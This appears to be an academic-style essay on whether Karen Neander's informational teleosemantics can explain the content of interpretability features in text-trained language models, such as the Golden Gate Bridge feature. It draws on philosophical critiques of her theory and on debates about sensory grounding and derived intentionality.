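# Does perception-based informational teleosemantics extend to features in text-trained models?

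## What is a text-trained feature, and what must a theory of content explain?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that try to explain why some states, such as beliefs, perceptions or patterns of firing in the brain, are about things. A state's content is what it is about, and this determines what would make the state correct or incorrect. Teleosemantic theories derive content from functions, in the sense that pumping blood is a function of the heart. The philosopher Karen Neander developed a version called informational teleosemantics, in which content depends on functions to carry information or to respond to something. She offered it only for states of sensory and perceptual systems. Language models, which are AI systems that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, also have internal states that researchers describe as being about things. A text-trained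 model, one whose training inputs and outputs are all text, has no eyes or ears, so it is not obvious that a theory built for perception applies to its states.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known state of this kind, a pattern of activity in the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The researchers also tried the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and in each case this pattern was on average more active than any other they had found. Pictures of the bridge activate it too.

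They then held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum while the model answered questions, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. For 24 hours, Anthropic let people chat online with a version of Claude in which the pattern was amplified. *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge in fog.

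Researchers call such a pattern a feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activations that is predictive of a concept's presence and causally relevant to it. In practice the structure is usually a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Templeton and colleagues found theirs with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that approximates each activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$:

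$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector and $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is the activity of feature $i$. Training penalises both the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the total feature activity, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 were active at a time, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Training uses no list of topics, and the researchers named the bridge feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it was most active.

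Later methods include transcoders, which apply the same kind of sparse decomposition to what a layer computes, and crosscoders, which look for features that several layers share. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released for its own open models, uses transcoders alongside sparse autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in prose and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions can contain false details, such as the name of a king whom the text never mentions. Sparse autoencoders may split one concept across several features or merge several concepts into one (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a model on some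 topic may be only one of several structures involved. Speaking of "the" bridge feature is therefore something of a simplification.

The labels are also open to challenge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already noted that weak activations are less specific, and they put more weight on strong ones, which affect the model's behaviour most. Labels for a single feature can differ too. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, one automatic label describes a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B as references to the Golden Gate landmark, while others describe it as the word "Golden" followed by a team or an award. The feature makes the token "retriever" more likely, so it looks much more like a feature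 for a word than for a bridge.

Better labelling would not settle what a feature is about. A feature that was active on every reference to the bridge and on nothing else would track the bridge, but it would track equally well the phrases that name the bridge, the passages about it, and the contexts in which words like "toll" are likely to follow. The definition that Barez and colleagues give does not determine which of these the feature is about, and it was not meant to, because it assumes that someone has already paired the feature with a concept. A theory of content must explain what would make the feature about a steel structure in California rather than about words.

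### From text to features

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, so it is not strictly a text-trained model. The "text-only training" that Templeton and colleagues mention is the training of the autoencoder. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) repeated the bridge experiment with an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta that handles only text.

A language model first receives text such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Llama's vocabulary, for example, divides "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el". Each token has an arbitrary number, which is used only to pick out a row in a table. That row is the token embedding, a vector whose values the model learned in training. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes token embeddings as in effect the model's lexicon, and compares them to older word vectors, in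 which words from similar contexts lie close together. At this stage "el" has the same vector in "Eiffel" as in any other word.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this Llama, and each layer adds to the vector at each position:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier positions. After this is added (giving $h'_\ell$), the MLP term transforms each position's vector separately. By the middle of the stack, the vector at "el" depends on the "E" and "iff" before it and on the rest of the preceding text. Such vectors are called contextual activations, and researchers look for most features in them. Louapre found the Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15, where it peaks on "el", the last piece of the name. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position,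 here "in", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should rank high.

Amplifying the feature also worked on Llama, though less smoothly than on Claude. At one strength the model described itself as a large metal structure, and at a somewhat higher strength it answered the same question with repetitive gibberish. Louapre found that simply instructing the model to mention the tower worked better than amplifying the feature. So the feature is causally relevant to what the model writes about the tower, but the evidence is rougher than the Claude demonstration might suggest.

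A model acquires most of its embeddings and other parameters during pre-training. It receives a stretch of text from a huge corpus and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable in that context. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this tends to give tokens with similar uses nearby vectors. Success is measured against the text itself. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), in asking what pre-training could select for, points out that pre-training does not detect whether a probable sentence is false.

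Post-training applies a different standard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Other kinds of post-training reward answers that pass a check, such as correct solutions to math problems. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that this sort of fine-tuning tends to select against false or incoherent outputs because they are false or incoherent. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had both been through post-training before anyone looked for landmark features in them, so it would take further argument to show that either feature is a product of next-token prediction alone.

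### What the theory has to deliver

A naturalistic theory of content explains aboutness using facts that do not already involve meaning, such as facts about causes and histories. The words "Golden Gate Bridge" get their meaning from the people who use them, and a feature might likewise be about the bridge only because a researcher labels it that way. The harder question is whether the feature has original intentionality, which is aboutness that does not derive from the aboutness of anything else. To have it, the feature must bear some relation to the bridge that holds whether or not anyone interprets the feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a theory of content two tasks, explaining what makes a state a representation and explaining why it has one content rather than another.

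Causation is the obvious relation to try, but it has trouble explaining error. Suppose that a state represents whatever causes it, and that Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since the fox caused her belief, the belief's content must be "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake. The same reasoning turns every apparent error into a correct representation of something broader. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It also arises for the bridge feature, which is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. If the feature represents whatever activates it, those activations are correct and the feature is about a loose class of landmarks. For them to be errors, something other than the present pattern of causes must make them so.

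Teleosemantics explains content in terms of functions. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts exist today as a result of how pumping helped the animals that had them. An item's selected-effects function is what selection favoured it, or earlier items of its type, for doing. Neander's 1991 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers physiology and ties function to natural selection on the genotype. Other philosophers let functions arise from learning or conditioning, or from the selective retention of connections in a brain. On all these accounts, an item can have a function and fail to perform it, as when a diseased heart can no longer pump. A theory of error needs this gap between function and performance.

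The other ingredient is information, in a sense weaker than meaning. On Neander's causal definition, one event carries information about another if the second causes the first, so smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke. A looser definition requires only that the two reliably occur together. A falling barometer carries information about a coming storm on the looser definition but not on the causal one, because the storm does not cause the barometer to fall. Similarly, a feature in a language model may correlate closely with the token that comes next, but that token cannot be its cause.

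Information in either sense is too common to amount to representation, and causes alone cannot explain misrepresentation, so informational teleosemantics adds functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with neurons in V1, an early visual area of the brain. Evolution selected these neurons for detecting edges because of their causal and informational relations to edges, so a neuron that fires when no edge is present misrepresents.

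Teleosemanticists disagree about whether a representation's content depends on the function of its producer, the mechanism that brings it about, or its consumer, the mechanism that uses it. Martinez's *A Mark of the Mental*, a review of Neander's 2017 book of the same name, illustrates the difference with a frog. When a small dark thing flies past, a state arises in the frog's visual system and the frog's tongue shoots out. On Ruth Millikan's consumer-based view, content depends on what must be the case for the state's users to succeed. Snapping benefited frogs because the things they caught were nutritious, so the state means roughly that there is food. On a producer-based theory such as Neander's, content depends on what the visual system has the function of responding to, which gives something like "small dark moving thing". Flies, food and small dark moving things occurred together throughout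 the frog's history, so each view must explain why only one of them is the content. For the bridge feature, the producer would be the earlier layers and the consumers the later ones, and the two views could again give different answers.

A language model has no evolutionary history, so teleosemantics can apply to it only if training can play the role of natural selection. From here on, this report assumes for the sake of argument that training does give a model's internal states functions, though philosophers dispute this. The assumption leaves open what function any particular feature has. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection and the finished weights as a record of the functions it selected. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also allows functions to come from learning and design, provided that the internal states reliably help to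 guide successful behaviour. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts that training selects ways of processing inputs, but finds it arguably difficult to identify in pre-training a function directed at things in the world. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises the more basic objection that selection can fix a state's content only where a system already makes organised use of that state, and that in a new kind of system, the first appearance of such use is what needs explaining.

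## What does Neander's theory say, and where does she limit it?

Neander gave informational teleosemantics its fullest statement in her book *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). Most of the theory concerns why a representation has one content rather than another. It has three parts: a causal theory (CT), an addition for systems whose states mirror a range of things in the world (CDAT), and a rule for choosing between nearer and more distant causes (the distality principle). All three rely on what she calls response functions.

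### Response functions and the causal theory

Critics objected that a state cannot have the function of carrying information in Neander's causal sense, since functions are selected effects and having a certain cause is not an effect of the state. Neander answers, as Martinez explains it, that a system can have the function of responding to something by doing something. Her example is melatonin, a hormone that makes animals sleepy. Many animals do better if they produce it when the light dims than when the light brightens or at random. So selection could favour producing melatonin specifically in response to dimming light. A gland that released it at noon would still make the animal sleepy, but would not perform its response function.

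Visual systems can have functions of this kind too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visual system goes into a state called RED when something red appears in a certain part of the scene. If selection favoured earlier visual systems partly for doing this, the system has the function of responding to red by going into RED. On Neander's view, RED is about red because the system has this function.

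Martinez accepts that response functions exist but points out that Millikan had already described one, that of the mechanism that matches a chameleon's skin to whatever it is sitting on. He also notes that such a function belongs to the producer. A gland may have the function of making melatonin at night, but it does not follow that melatonin has the function of carrying information about the time of day. Neander deals with this by definition. When she says that a state has the function of carrying information about something, she means only that the system has the function of producing the state in response to that thing. For a feature in a language model, the relevant function would therefore belong to the earlier layers, which produce the feature.

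Under CT, a sensory-perceptual event of type R has the content "there's C" if and only if the system it occurs in has the function of producing R-type events in response to events of type C, "in virtue of their C-ness".

The toad example shows why the last phrase matters. When a brown millipede crosses a toad's path, T5-2 cells in the toad's midbrain fire, and the toad turns to catch it. The millipede is brown, edible, and long and thin, but only its shape and movement affect whether the cells fire. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, notes that they also fire at a red earthworm that toads find distasteful, so the cells are not responding to edibility. According to CT, their firing therefore has a content like "something wormlike is moving there" rather than "there is food".

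Neander uses the same phrase against a puzzle about the invented property "grue". Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2040, or if it is blue and no one does. Every green thing that any ancestor saw was also grue, so the puzzle is why visual states represent green rather than grue. She answers that a system responding to grueness would have to be ready to change its responses in 2040, and visual systems have nothing that tracks the date.

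Martinez objects that CT can make contents only as definite as causes are, and that what counts as the cause often depends on context. One can reasonably say that a toad responds to bugs by responding to how they look. The 1959 paper that began the discussion of frogs described "a system for detecting an accessible bug". The causal requirement may also exclude too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ganson argues that CT cannot explain how the visual system represents distance when it relies on cues that correlate with distance but have no causal connection with it. Collier would replace causation with statistical covariation, but the toad's cells would then represent both bugs and how they look.

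### Analogs and the missing shade of blue

CT works only where the system has a history of responding to what it represents. David Hume imagined someone who had seen every shade of blue except one. If a shade never occurred while selection was shaping the visual system, selection cannot have favoured responding to it, so CT gives a state produced by that shade no content of its own. Yet the visual system may well enter a new state when the shade first appears, and it seems natural to say that this state represents the shade.

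Neander's remedy is CDAT ("Causally Driven Analogs and Teleosemantics"), which relies on second-order similarity, a match between two sets of relations. For example, if a neuron fires faster for louder sounds, its firing rates for two quiet sounds are closer to each other than to its rate for a loud one, just as the quiet sounds are closer to each other in loudness. The relations match even though the firing does not resemble a sound. Neander calls such states analogs of what they represent, using "analog" in contrast to "arbitrary", not "digital". On CDAT, a system can have the function of producing a whole range of states as analogs of a range of external items, in response to those items. Each state then represents the item that corresponds to it, so a new shade can be represented through its place among neighbouring shades. Martinez adds that CDAT helps with levels of generality, such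 as whether a state represents red or only scarlet.

In their review of Neander's book, *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, Mendelovici and Bourget (2019) argue that a state's place among its neighbours is not enough to fix its content. Suppose a system represents acceleration with five states, S1 to S5. Selection favoured it for producing S1 at zero acceleration, S2 between 0 and 1 m/s², and S5 above 5 m/s². S3 and S4 never occurred during that history. They are left to cover accelerations from 1 to 5 m/s², but nothing determines where to divide that range. S3 could represent 1 to 2 and S4 represent 2 to 5, or S3 could represent 1 to 4 and S4 represent 4 to 5. Both assignments keep the states in the right order. Requiring equal steps between states to represent equal differences in acceleration would narrow the choice, but Neander allows analog systems to distort distances. CDAT therefore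 selects none of the many assignments that fit the system's history. Mendelovici and Bourget call this the interpolation problem.

Neander's *A Mark of the Mental*, which came out before the review, does not solve the problem of new contents. She dismisses Hume's case as "too far-fetched to worry us". Mendelovici and Bourget (2020) respond in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality* that people do represent some colours, perhaps certain neon ones, that may never have occurred in the relevant history. *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* mentions that critics see representing new states of affairs as a difficulty for standard teleosemantics in general, so the problem is not specific to Neander's theory.

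Selection can favour dispositions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so a defender could argue that a single disposition might cover the whole range of accelerations, including those that never occurred. But a disposition that divided the range at 2 m/s² would have behaved exactly like one that divided it at 4 in every case that affected selection. The mechanism that evolved would do one or the other, but what it would do is not automatically what it has the function of doing. It may be better to accept that S3 and S4 have somewhat indefinite contents. Mendelovici and Bourget themselves allow, in their 2020 paper, that the representations of cognitive science might be like this. That seems tolerable for a sense organ that is seldom exposed to new values, but it would be less so for a language model, which receives new combinations of words all the time.

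Colour is also an awkward example for CDAT. Mendelovici and Bourget point out that the visual states for certain shades of violet and red are more like each other than either is like the state for a certain yellow. But the surface properties that produce the violet and red states are each more like the one that produces the yellow state than they are like each other. Neander accepts this mismatch. If so, colour states are not analogs of the surface properties and must get their contents from CT, so CDAT does not explain how we represent the missing shade of blue after all. CDAT could still apply to other ranges, such as loudness.

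### The distality principle and the whole procedure

When someone sees a cow, the visual system can respond to the cow only by responding to the light it reflects. So if selection favoured responding to cows, it also favoured responding to that light, and CT gives the resulting state both contents. But the state should have only the cow as its content, since people see cows and not patterns of light.

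Neander's distality principle relies on an asymmetry. The visual system has the function of responding to cows by responding to light, but not of responding to light by responding to cows. Responding to light is the means of responding to cows, so the state represents the cow. Neander applies the principle only to candidates that already satisfy CT or CDAT, so it cannot restore a property that CT has excluded, such as being food.

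The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports disagreement about whether the principle fits the rest of the theory. Price and Artiga question its consistency with Neander's basic idea. Schulte defends its consistency but argues that it yields the wrong contents in some hypothetical cases and, arguably, in some actual ones, such as smell. Martinez raises a difficulty from information theory. If the distant cause $C$ affects the state $R$ only through the nearer cause $Q$, then

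$$I(R;C) \le I(R;Q)$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. So $R$ carries at least as much information about the light as about the cow. This does not contradict Neander, who means causation when she writes of information. But she sometimes also appeals to what an animal can actually discriminate, and by that standard the light looks like the better candidate. The asymmetry between means and end seems to survive the objection, because it concerns why selection favoured the response and not how closely the state tracks each cause. It does require a claim about history, though, which is easier to make for cows than for many other things.

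Mendelovici and Bourget's review combines the three parts into a procedure. It begins with a state R that is already a sensory-perceptual representation:

1. If the system that produces R has the function of turning out analogs of external things in response to those things, R represents the thing of which it is an analog.
2. Otherwise, if the system has the function of responding to something by producing R, R represents that thing.
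3. If the step that applies yields several candidates along a causal chain, R represents only the most distant one.

The starting condition matters for language models because the procedure cannot establish that R meets it. Neander briefly suggests that a representational system is one that evolved to mirror the external world. Mendelovici and Bourget find it unclear how this covers states that get their content from CT, which need not be analogs of anything. In their 2020 paper, they say a complete theory also needs an account of when a representation counts as sensory-perceptual. So before using the procedure to determine the bridge feature's content, one must show that the feature is the kind of state to which the procedure applies.

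### Two constraints on visual content

Before presenting her theory, Neander looked for independent constraints on what a visual state can represent, because she did not want to settle disputed cases by appealing to the theory itself. She took two from the way scientists explain vision. The first is that perceptual representations must be normally causally sensitive to what they represent. The second is that "visual content must be extracted from the retinas by subsequent processing". Retinas carry information about visible features such as shape and location. Later processing may infer something invisible, such as whether an object is nutritious, but the inference must ultimately rest on the visible features.

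The toad illustrates both. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, explains that three kinds of cell carry signals from the toad's retina to its midbrain, none of which responds in a pattern that matches the toad's behaviour. The match appears only after further processing, in the T5-2 cells, which are sensitive to wormlike movement and not to food as such. Although Egan criticises other parts of the book, she thinks this chapter should end the dispute among teleosemanticists about what frogs and toads represent.

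Collier disagrees because he thinks a theory of content should also explain why the toad snaps, and a wormlike shape does not explain this by itself. Neander thinks explanations of visual processing have a different purpose from explanations of why an ability evolved, and that content in her sense belongs to the first kind.

Mendelovici and Bourget object that the constraints are not really independent of causal theories of content. The requirement of causal sensitivity is close to a vague statement of such a theory, so anyone who rejects causal theories will reject it too. The extraction requirement has the same weakness if "extracted" means that a later state carries part of the information in an earlier one. The objection seems right. The constraints may help to choose between theories that already give causes a central place, but they cannot do much to persuade anyone else. The extraction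 requirement is also explicitly about eyes, so to extend it beyond vision, one would have to say what plays the part of the retina.

### The limit and the reasons for it

Neander offers CT only for nonconceptual sensory-perceptual representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* explains that a nonconceptual state can represent the world even if its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify what it represents. A toad can represent something wormlike on its left without having the concept of a worm. According to Martinez, the theory covers the representations that make a person's perceptual experiences accurate, illusory or hallucinatory. It also covers subpersonal states, which belong to part of the brain rather than to the whole person, such as one that tracks the orientation of an edge. It leaves out the conceptual content of thoughts, beliefs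 and desires, though this does not amount to denying that those states have content.

So the theory can cover states that are unconscious and quite unlike ordinary experiences. A language model's feature could fall outside the theory's range because it is conceptual or because it is not sensory-perceptual, but not just because it is a small part of a larger mechanism.

Neander limits her theory to perception partly because perception is more tractable. Her aim is "to solve the part of Brentano's problem that is within reach", the problem being to explain how mental states can be about anything. Thoughts raise difficulties for a causal theory that perception does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that thoughts about tomorrow are never caused by tomorrow. Collier mentions that someone can have the concept of a toad without being able to tell toads from frogs. Neither is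 a problem for a theory that leaves concepts out. Egan describes such a limit as standard practice among naturalistic philosophers, who expect that studying simple cases will eventually help to explain sophisticated human thought.

According to Mendelovici and Bourget's review, Neander also starts from the assumption that most aboutness ultimately derives from the original intentionality of nonconceptual sensory-perceptual states, and perhaps of some core concepts. If this is right, a theory of perception would cover most original intentionality. But if a language model had no perception, and no core concepts with original intentionality, the aboutness of its features would presumably have to derive from something outside it, such as the people who wrote its training text.

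Martinez reports that Neander also defends her choice of subject by pointing out that cognitive scientists routinely posit such states. For example, they infer how normal vision works from the difficulties of people with brain damage, and this requires a notion of function that allows for malfunction and a notion of representation that allows for error.

Her "methodological argument" goes further. As Egan sets it out, physiologists explain bodies and brains using a notion of function that allows for malfunction. Some of the brain's functions are cognitive, and cognitive scientists analyse them using the same notion. They also treat cognition as information processing, in the sense of "information" that is weaker than meaning. Neander concludes that cognitive science already posits the "normative aboutness" that informational teleosemantics needs, with the norms coming from functions and the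 aboutness from information.

Egan denies that computational explanations rely on functions of this kind. The vision scientist David Marr explained edge detection by a mathematical operation on light intensities across the retina, together with facts about the normal environment that make the operation useful. The eye's evolutionary history has no role in this explanation. Egan thinks the computation supplies its own standard of correctness. If an adding device enters the states that stand for 57 and 43 and then the state that stands for 99, it has made a mistake, whatever its history. Biologists can work out a selected function once they know what a cell responds to, but by then the explanation is complete.

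In an earlier chapter, Neander argues that scientists need functions to distinguish normal from abnormal functioning and to describe how a species is built, leaving pathology aside. Egan's adder shows that a computation can provide a standard of error without a history, but only under an interpretation that matches the device's states to numbers. This may be enough for cognitive science, but it is less help in explaining original intentionality, which should not depend on anyone's interpretation.

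Mendelovici and Bourget also point out that even if cognitive science does posit functions to carry information, it does not follow that these functions are sufficient for intentionality, or that nothing else could produce it. Neander's argument therefore gives no reason to think that a state outside the range of her theory lacks content. The argument also does not carry over directly to language models, because it relies on what the mind and brain sciences posit, and the definition of a feature in Barez and colleagues' survey mentions prediction and causal relevance but not function.

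Neander says little about how to treat concepts. She uses "kolors" for the surface properties that colour vision has the function of responding to, and holds that visual states represent them. But she grants that colour words and concepts might have different contents, so she does not assume that a concept simply inherits the content of a perceptual state. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories is a little more specific, suggesting that the functions that determine the content of most concepts come from processes such as learning rather than directly from natural selection (Philosophie.ch's *Karen Neander* lists an earlier version of the entry among her works). The entry also says that connecting modest theories like hers to a full account of concepts remains a challenge.

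### Everyday aboutness and states of the brain

Mendelovici and Bourget's main worry is that Neander changes the subject in her book. She introduces intentionality with everyday examples, such as tasting coffee, recalling a white sandy beach and imagining a walk on Mars, but then deals almost entirely with subpersonal states, such as the firing of T5-2 cells. She argues that these states are intentional too, partly because they can be in error. The reviewers reply that this test is too permissive, because Jerry Fodor's rival theory also describes states that can be in error, and on Neander's own view satisfying his theory does not make a state intentional.

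In their 2020 paper, Mendelovici and Bourget use colour to argue that the difference matters. People seem to see colours as simple qualities, and introspection reveals nothing about how surfaces reflect light. But on Neander's theory, colour experiences represent reflectance properties. Mendelovici and Bourget take this mismatch as a sign that her theory describes something other than the intentionality people know from their own experience.

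Neander offers something like a reply in a footnote, where she says that her broad use of "intentionality" is "in part just stipulative" and that she wants to connect traditional discussions with scientific explanations of what is at base the same subject matter. She doesn't defend the assumption that the subject matter is the same. Her general method gives her a better answer, because it holds that claims about content should fit the best scientific explanation of the relevant abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says of teleological theories in general that being able to recognise water does not make someone an expert on what water is. Introspection would then have no special authority over what colour experiences represent. Mendelovici and Bourget agree that claims about content should fit the science, but they think one cannot assume at the outset that the science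 of information processing is about everyday intentionality.

Mendelovici and Bourget conclude that Neander may have a good theory of representation as cognitive scientists understand it, even if she has not explained the everyday kind. This matters for the bridge feature, which is more like the firing of a toad's T5-2 cells than someone's memory of a beach. If they are right, even a feature that met every condition of Neander's theory would have content only in the cognitive scientist's sense, and it would still be an open question whether the feature had original intentionality.

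## Does the limit deny content to other states, or leave them undecided?

CT gives contents only to states that are already sensory-perceptual representations, and it implies nothing about other states. So if the bridge feature is not such a representation, Neander's theory leaves its content undecided rather than implying that it has none. The theory also leaves undecided the content of a person's belief that the Golden Gate Bridge is in California, and that belief is certainly about something.

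Her theory rules out content only for states within its range, where the right function is necessary as well as sufficient for content. If the bridge feature were sensory-perceptual, but the earlier layers had no function of producing it in response to the bridge or as an analog of the bridge, the feature would not be about the bridge.

Neander briefly suggests that representational systems evolved to mirror the world, but this does not supply a more general test. She leaves it to the correct theory of content to specify what kind of mirroring is required, and she has no such theory for states outside perception. So for those states, she has not specified any mirroring that a feature could lack.

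### The argument from derived intentionality

A case for denial needs a further premise. The obvious place to look for one is Neander's assumption about where original intentionality comes from. The argument would go like this:

1. Only nonconceptual sensory-perceptual states, and perhaps some core concepts, have original intentionality.
2. All other content derives from the content of these.
3. A text-trained model has no sensory-perceptual states and no core concepts.
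4. So its features have no content of their own.

This goes further than Neander, who assumes only that most intentionality derives from these sources. Mendelovici and Bourget (2020) likewise say that sensory-perceptual intentionality arguably includes most original intentionality, and that a full account would have to cover every instance. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and one might turn up in an unfamiliar case like a language model.

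She also starts from this assumption in her book rather than establishing it. According to Mendelovici and Bourget, defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory, which traces intentionality to conscious experience, have developed this way of dividing the problem in more detail. Someone who accepted premise 1 for those defenders' reasons would deny content to a feature because the model was not conscious, and giving the model a camera would not necessarily give the feature content.

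Informational teleosemantics as a general view might seem to support premise 1. Mendelovici and Bourget take it to require that some combination of information and functions be necessary for original intentionality, at least in the actual world. This requirement would exclude some states, but not because they are non-sensory, and a feature with a function to carry information could meet it. On their reading, Neander's methodological argument does not establish the requirement.

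### Thinkers without senses

Premise 1 closely resembles a claim in the debate over language models, that genuine thought requires senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against this claim by describing pure thinkers, beings that can think but have never had senses or even mental imagery. An early example is the "floating man" of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, a man who comes into existence fully formed in empty space, with his vision shrouded and his limbs held apart so that they do not touch. Avicenna held that the man would still affirm his own existence.

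Chalmers notes that the floating man has senses he is not using, so he is not quite a pure thinker. A better case is an AI system with no inputs that starts by thinking about arithmetic and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers finds such a system conceivable and concludes that it is possible unless something about the nature of thought rules it out. Strong concept empiricism, which holds that sensory experience or representation partly constitutes every concept, might rule it out. Chalmers replies that the psychological evidence supports this view for some concepts, such as *red*, but not for others, such as *two*. Even Lawrence Barsalou, who defends the strong view for humans, allows that an AI system might have concepts with no sensory basis.

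A defender of premise 1 could answer that it covers only original intentionality that actually exists, so a merely possible thinker is not a counterexample. Chalmers also imagines his pure thinkers as conscious, and says that he is not offering a positive theory of what gives thoughts their content. But restricting premise 1 to actual cases makes it a generalisation from humans and other animals. Language models actually exist too, so applying the generalisation to them assumes what the argument was supposed to show.

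Chalmers also considers what a pure thinker could think about, which matters more for the bridge feature. He allows it concepts of logic, number, cause, truth and itself, with which it could form hypotheses about the structure of the world. But it arguably could not have the concepts *Barack Obama* or *water*, since these require a causal connection to Obama or to water. At best it could have descriptions that picked them out. The concept *Golden Gate Bridge* presumably requires a causal connection to the bridge too.

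Language models do have inputs, so Chalmers compares them instead with "pure thinker/talkers", which understand and produce language. A thinker/talker that received enough sentences about Obama could come to think about him, as people do with someone they have only read about. It would get the name from speakers whose use of it goes back partly to Obama himself. Two physically identical thinker/talkers could refer to different substances by "water" if one lived on Earth and the other on a planet where some other liquid went by that name. Chalmers does not claim that language models are thinker/talkers. If they are, a feature could be about the bridge even though the model has no senses, but its content would depend on the people who wrote about the bridge. That fits premise 2 rather well.

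Premise 3 is less secure than it looks. Whether a text-trained model has sensory states depends partly on whether tokens can count as sensory input. As for core concepts, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the meaning of a word like "and" may consist entirely in inferences. If a model learned the relevant relations from text, its representation of "and" might be as meaningful as any such representation can be. But they treat logical words as a special case because these words do not stand for things in the world. So this exception might support attributing content to a feature for conjunction, but not to one for a bridge.

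### Content that derives from other systems

Even if we grant all the argument's premises, its conclusion is ambiguous. Coelho Mollo and Millière call a representation basic if its content does not derive from other states that already have content. Edge detectors in V1 are good candidates. Shape detectors further along in the visual system are not basic, because their content derives partly from the edge detectors' content.

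This distinction is separate from the one between intrinsic and extrinsic meaning. A state has intrinsic meaning if what it means does not depend on someone interpreting it. The sentences people utter are non-basic, since their meaning derives from beliefs and intentions, but they still have intrinsic meaning. A word that ants happen to trace in the sand has only extrinsic meaning, because it means only what an onlooker reads into it.

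Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that language models can have non-basic representations with intrinsic meaning. They give the example of enriched uranium, which most people have never been near and know of only from others, yet their thoughts are still about it. A language model, they suggest, is one more link in the same chain of testimony. The model's states came to be about uranium through people, but they don't depend on anyone continuing to interpret them.

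If "no content of their own" means that features lack original intentionality, the argument may well be right about the bridge feature. But the phrase could also mean that the feature is about the bridge only because a researcher labels it that way, and that conclusion does not follow.

The comparison with shape detectors is imperfect because edge detectors pass signals to them inside one brain, while the bridge feature would have to get its content from other people's minds through text. Also, a person who picks up the word "uranium" usually intends to use it as others do. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), describes several attempts to do without this intention. Koch argues that a model's design can replace it by ensuring continuity with past usage. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough for borrowing a word's reference.

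These proposals explain how the words a model produces could refer. A feature cannot borrow a reference through repetition, because it is not a word and nobody was using it before training produced it. Something else must connect it to the chain of testimony, and Coelho Mollo and Millière look for that connection in the functions that training creates.

Inheritance may not cover everything that models write, either. Millière and Buckner discuss what Lederman and Mahowald call the novel reference problem. Models seem able to name things they have just made, such as parts of a picture built from keyboard characters. Such a name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model may have the necessary intentions if attributing them gives the most tractable explanation of its behaviour. If they are right, premise 2 is doubtful even for some of the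 model's words.

### Harnad's demand for a sensory base

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad gives a more direct reason to think that content must start with the senses. He imagines trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more meaningless symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Cryptologists can sometimes decipher ancient languages from symbols alone, but they already have a first language and experience of the world.

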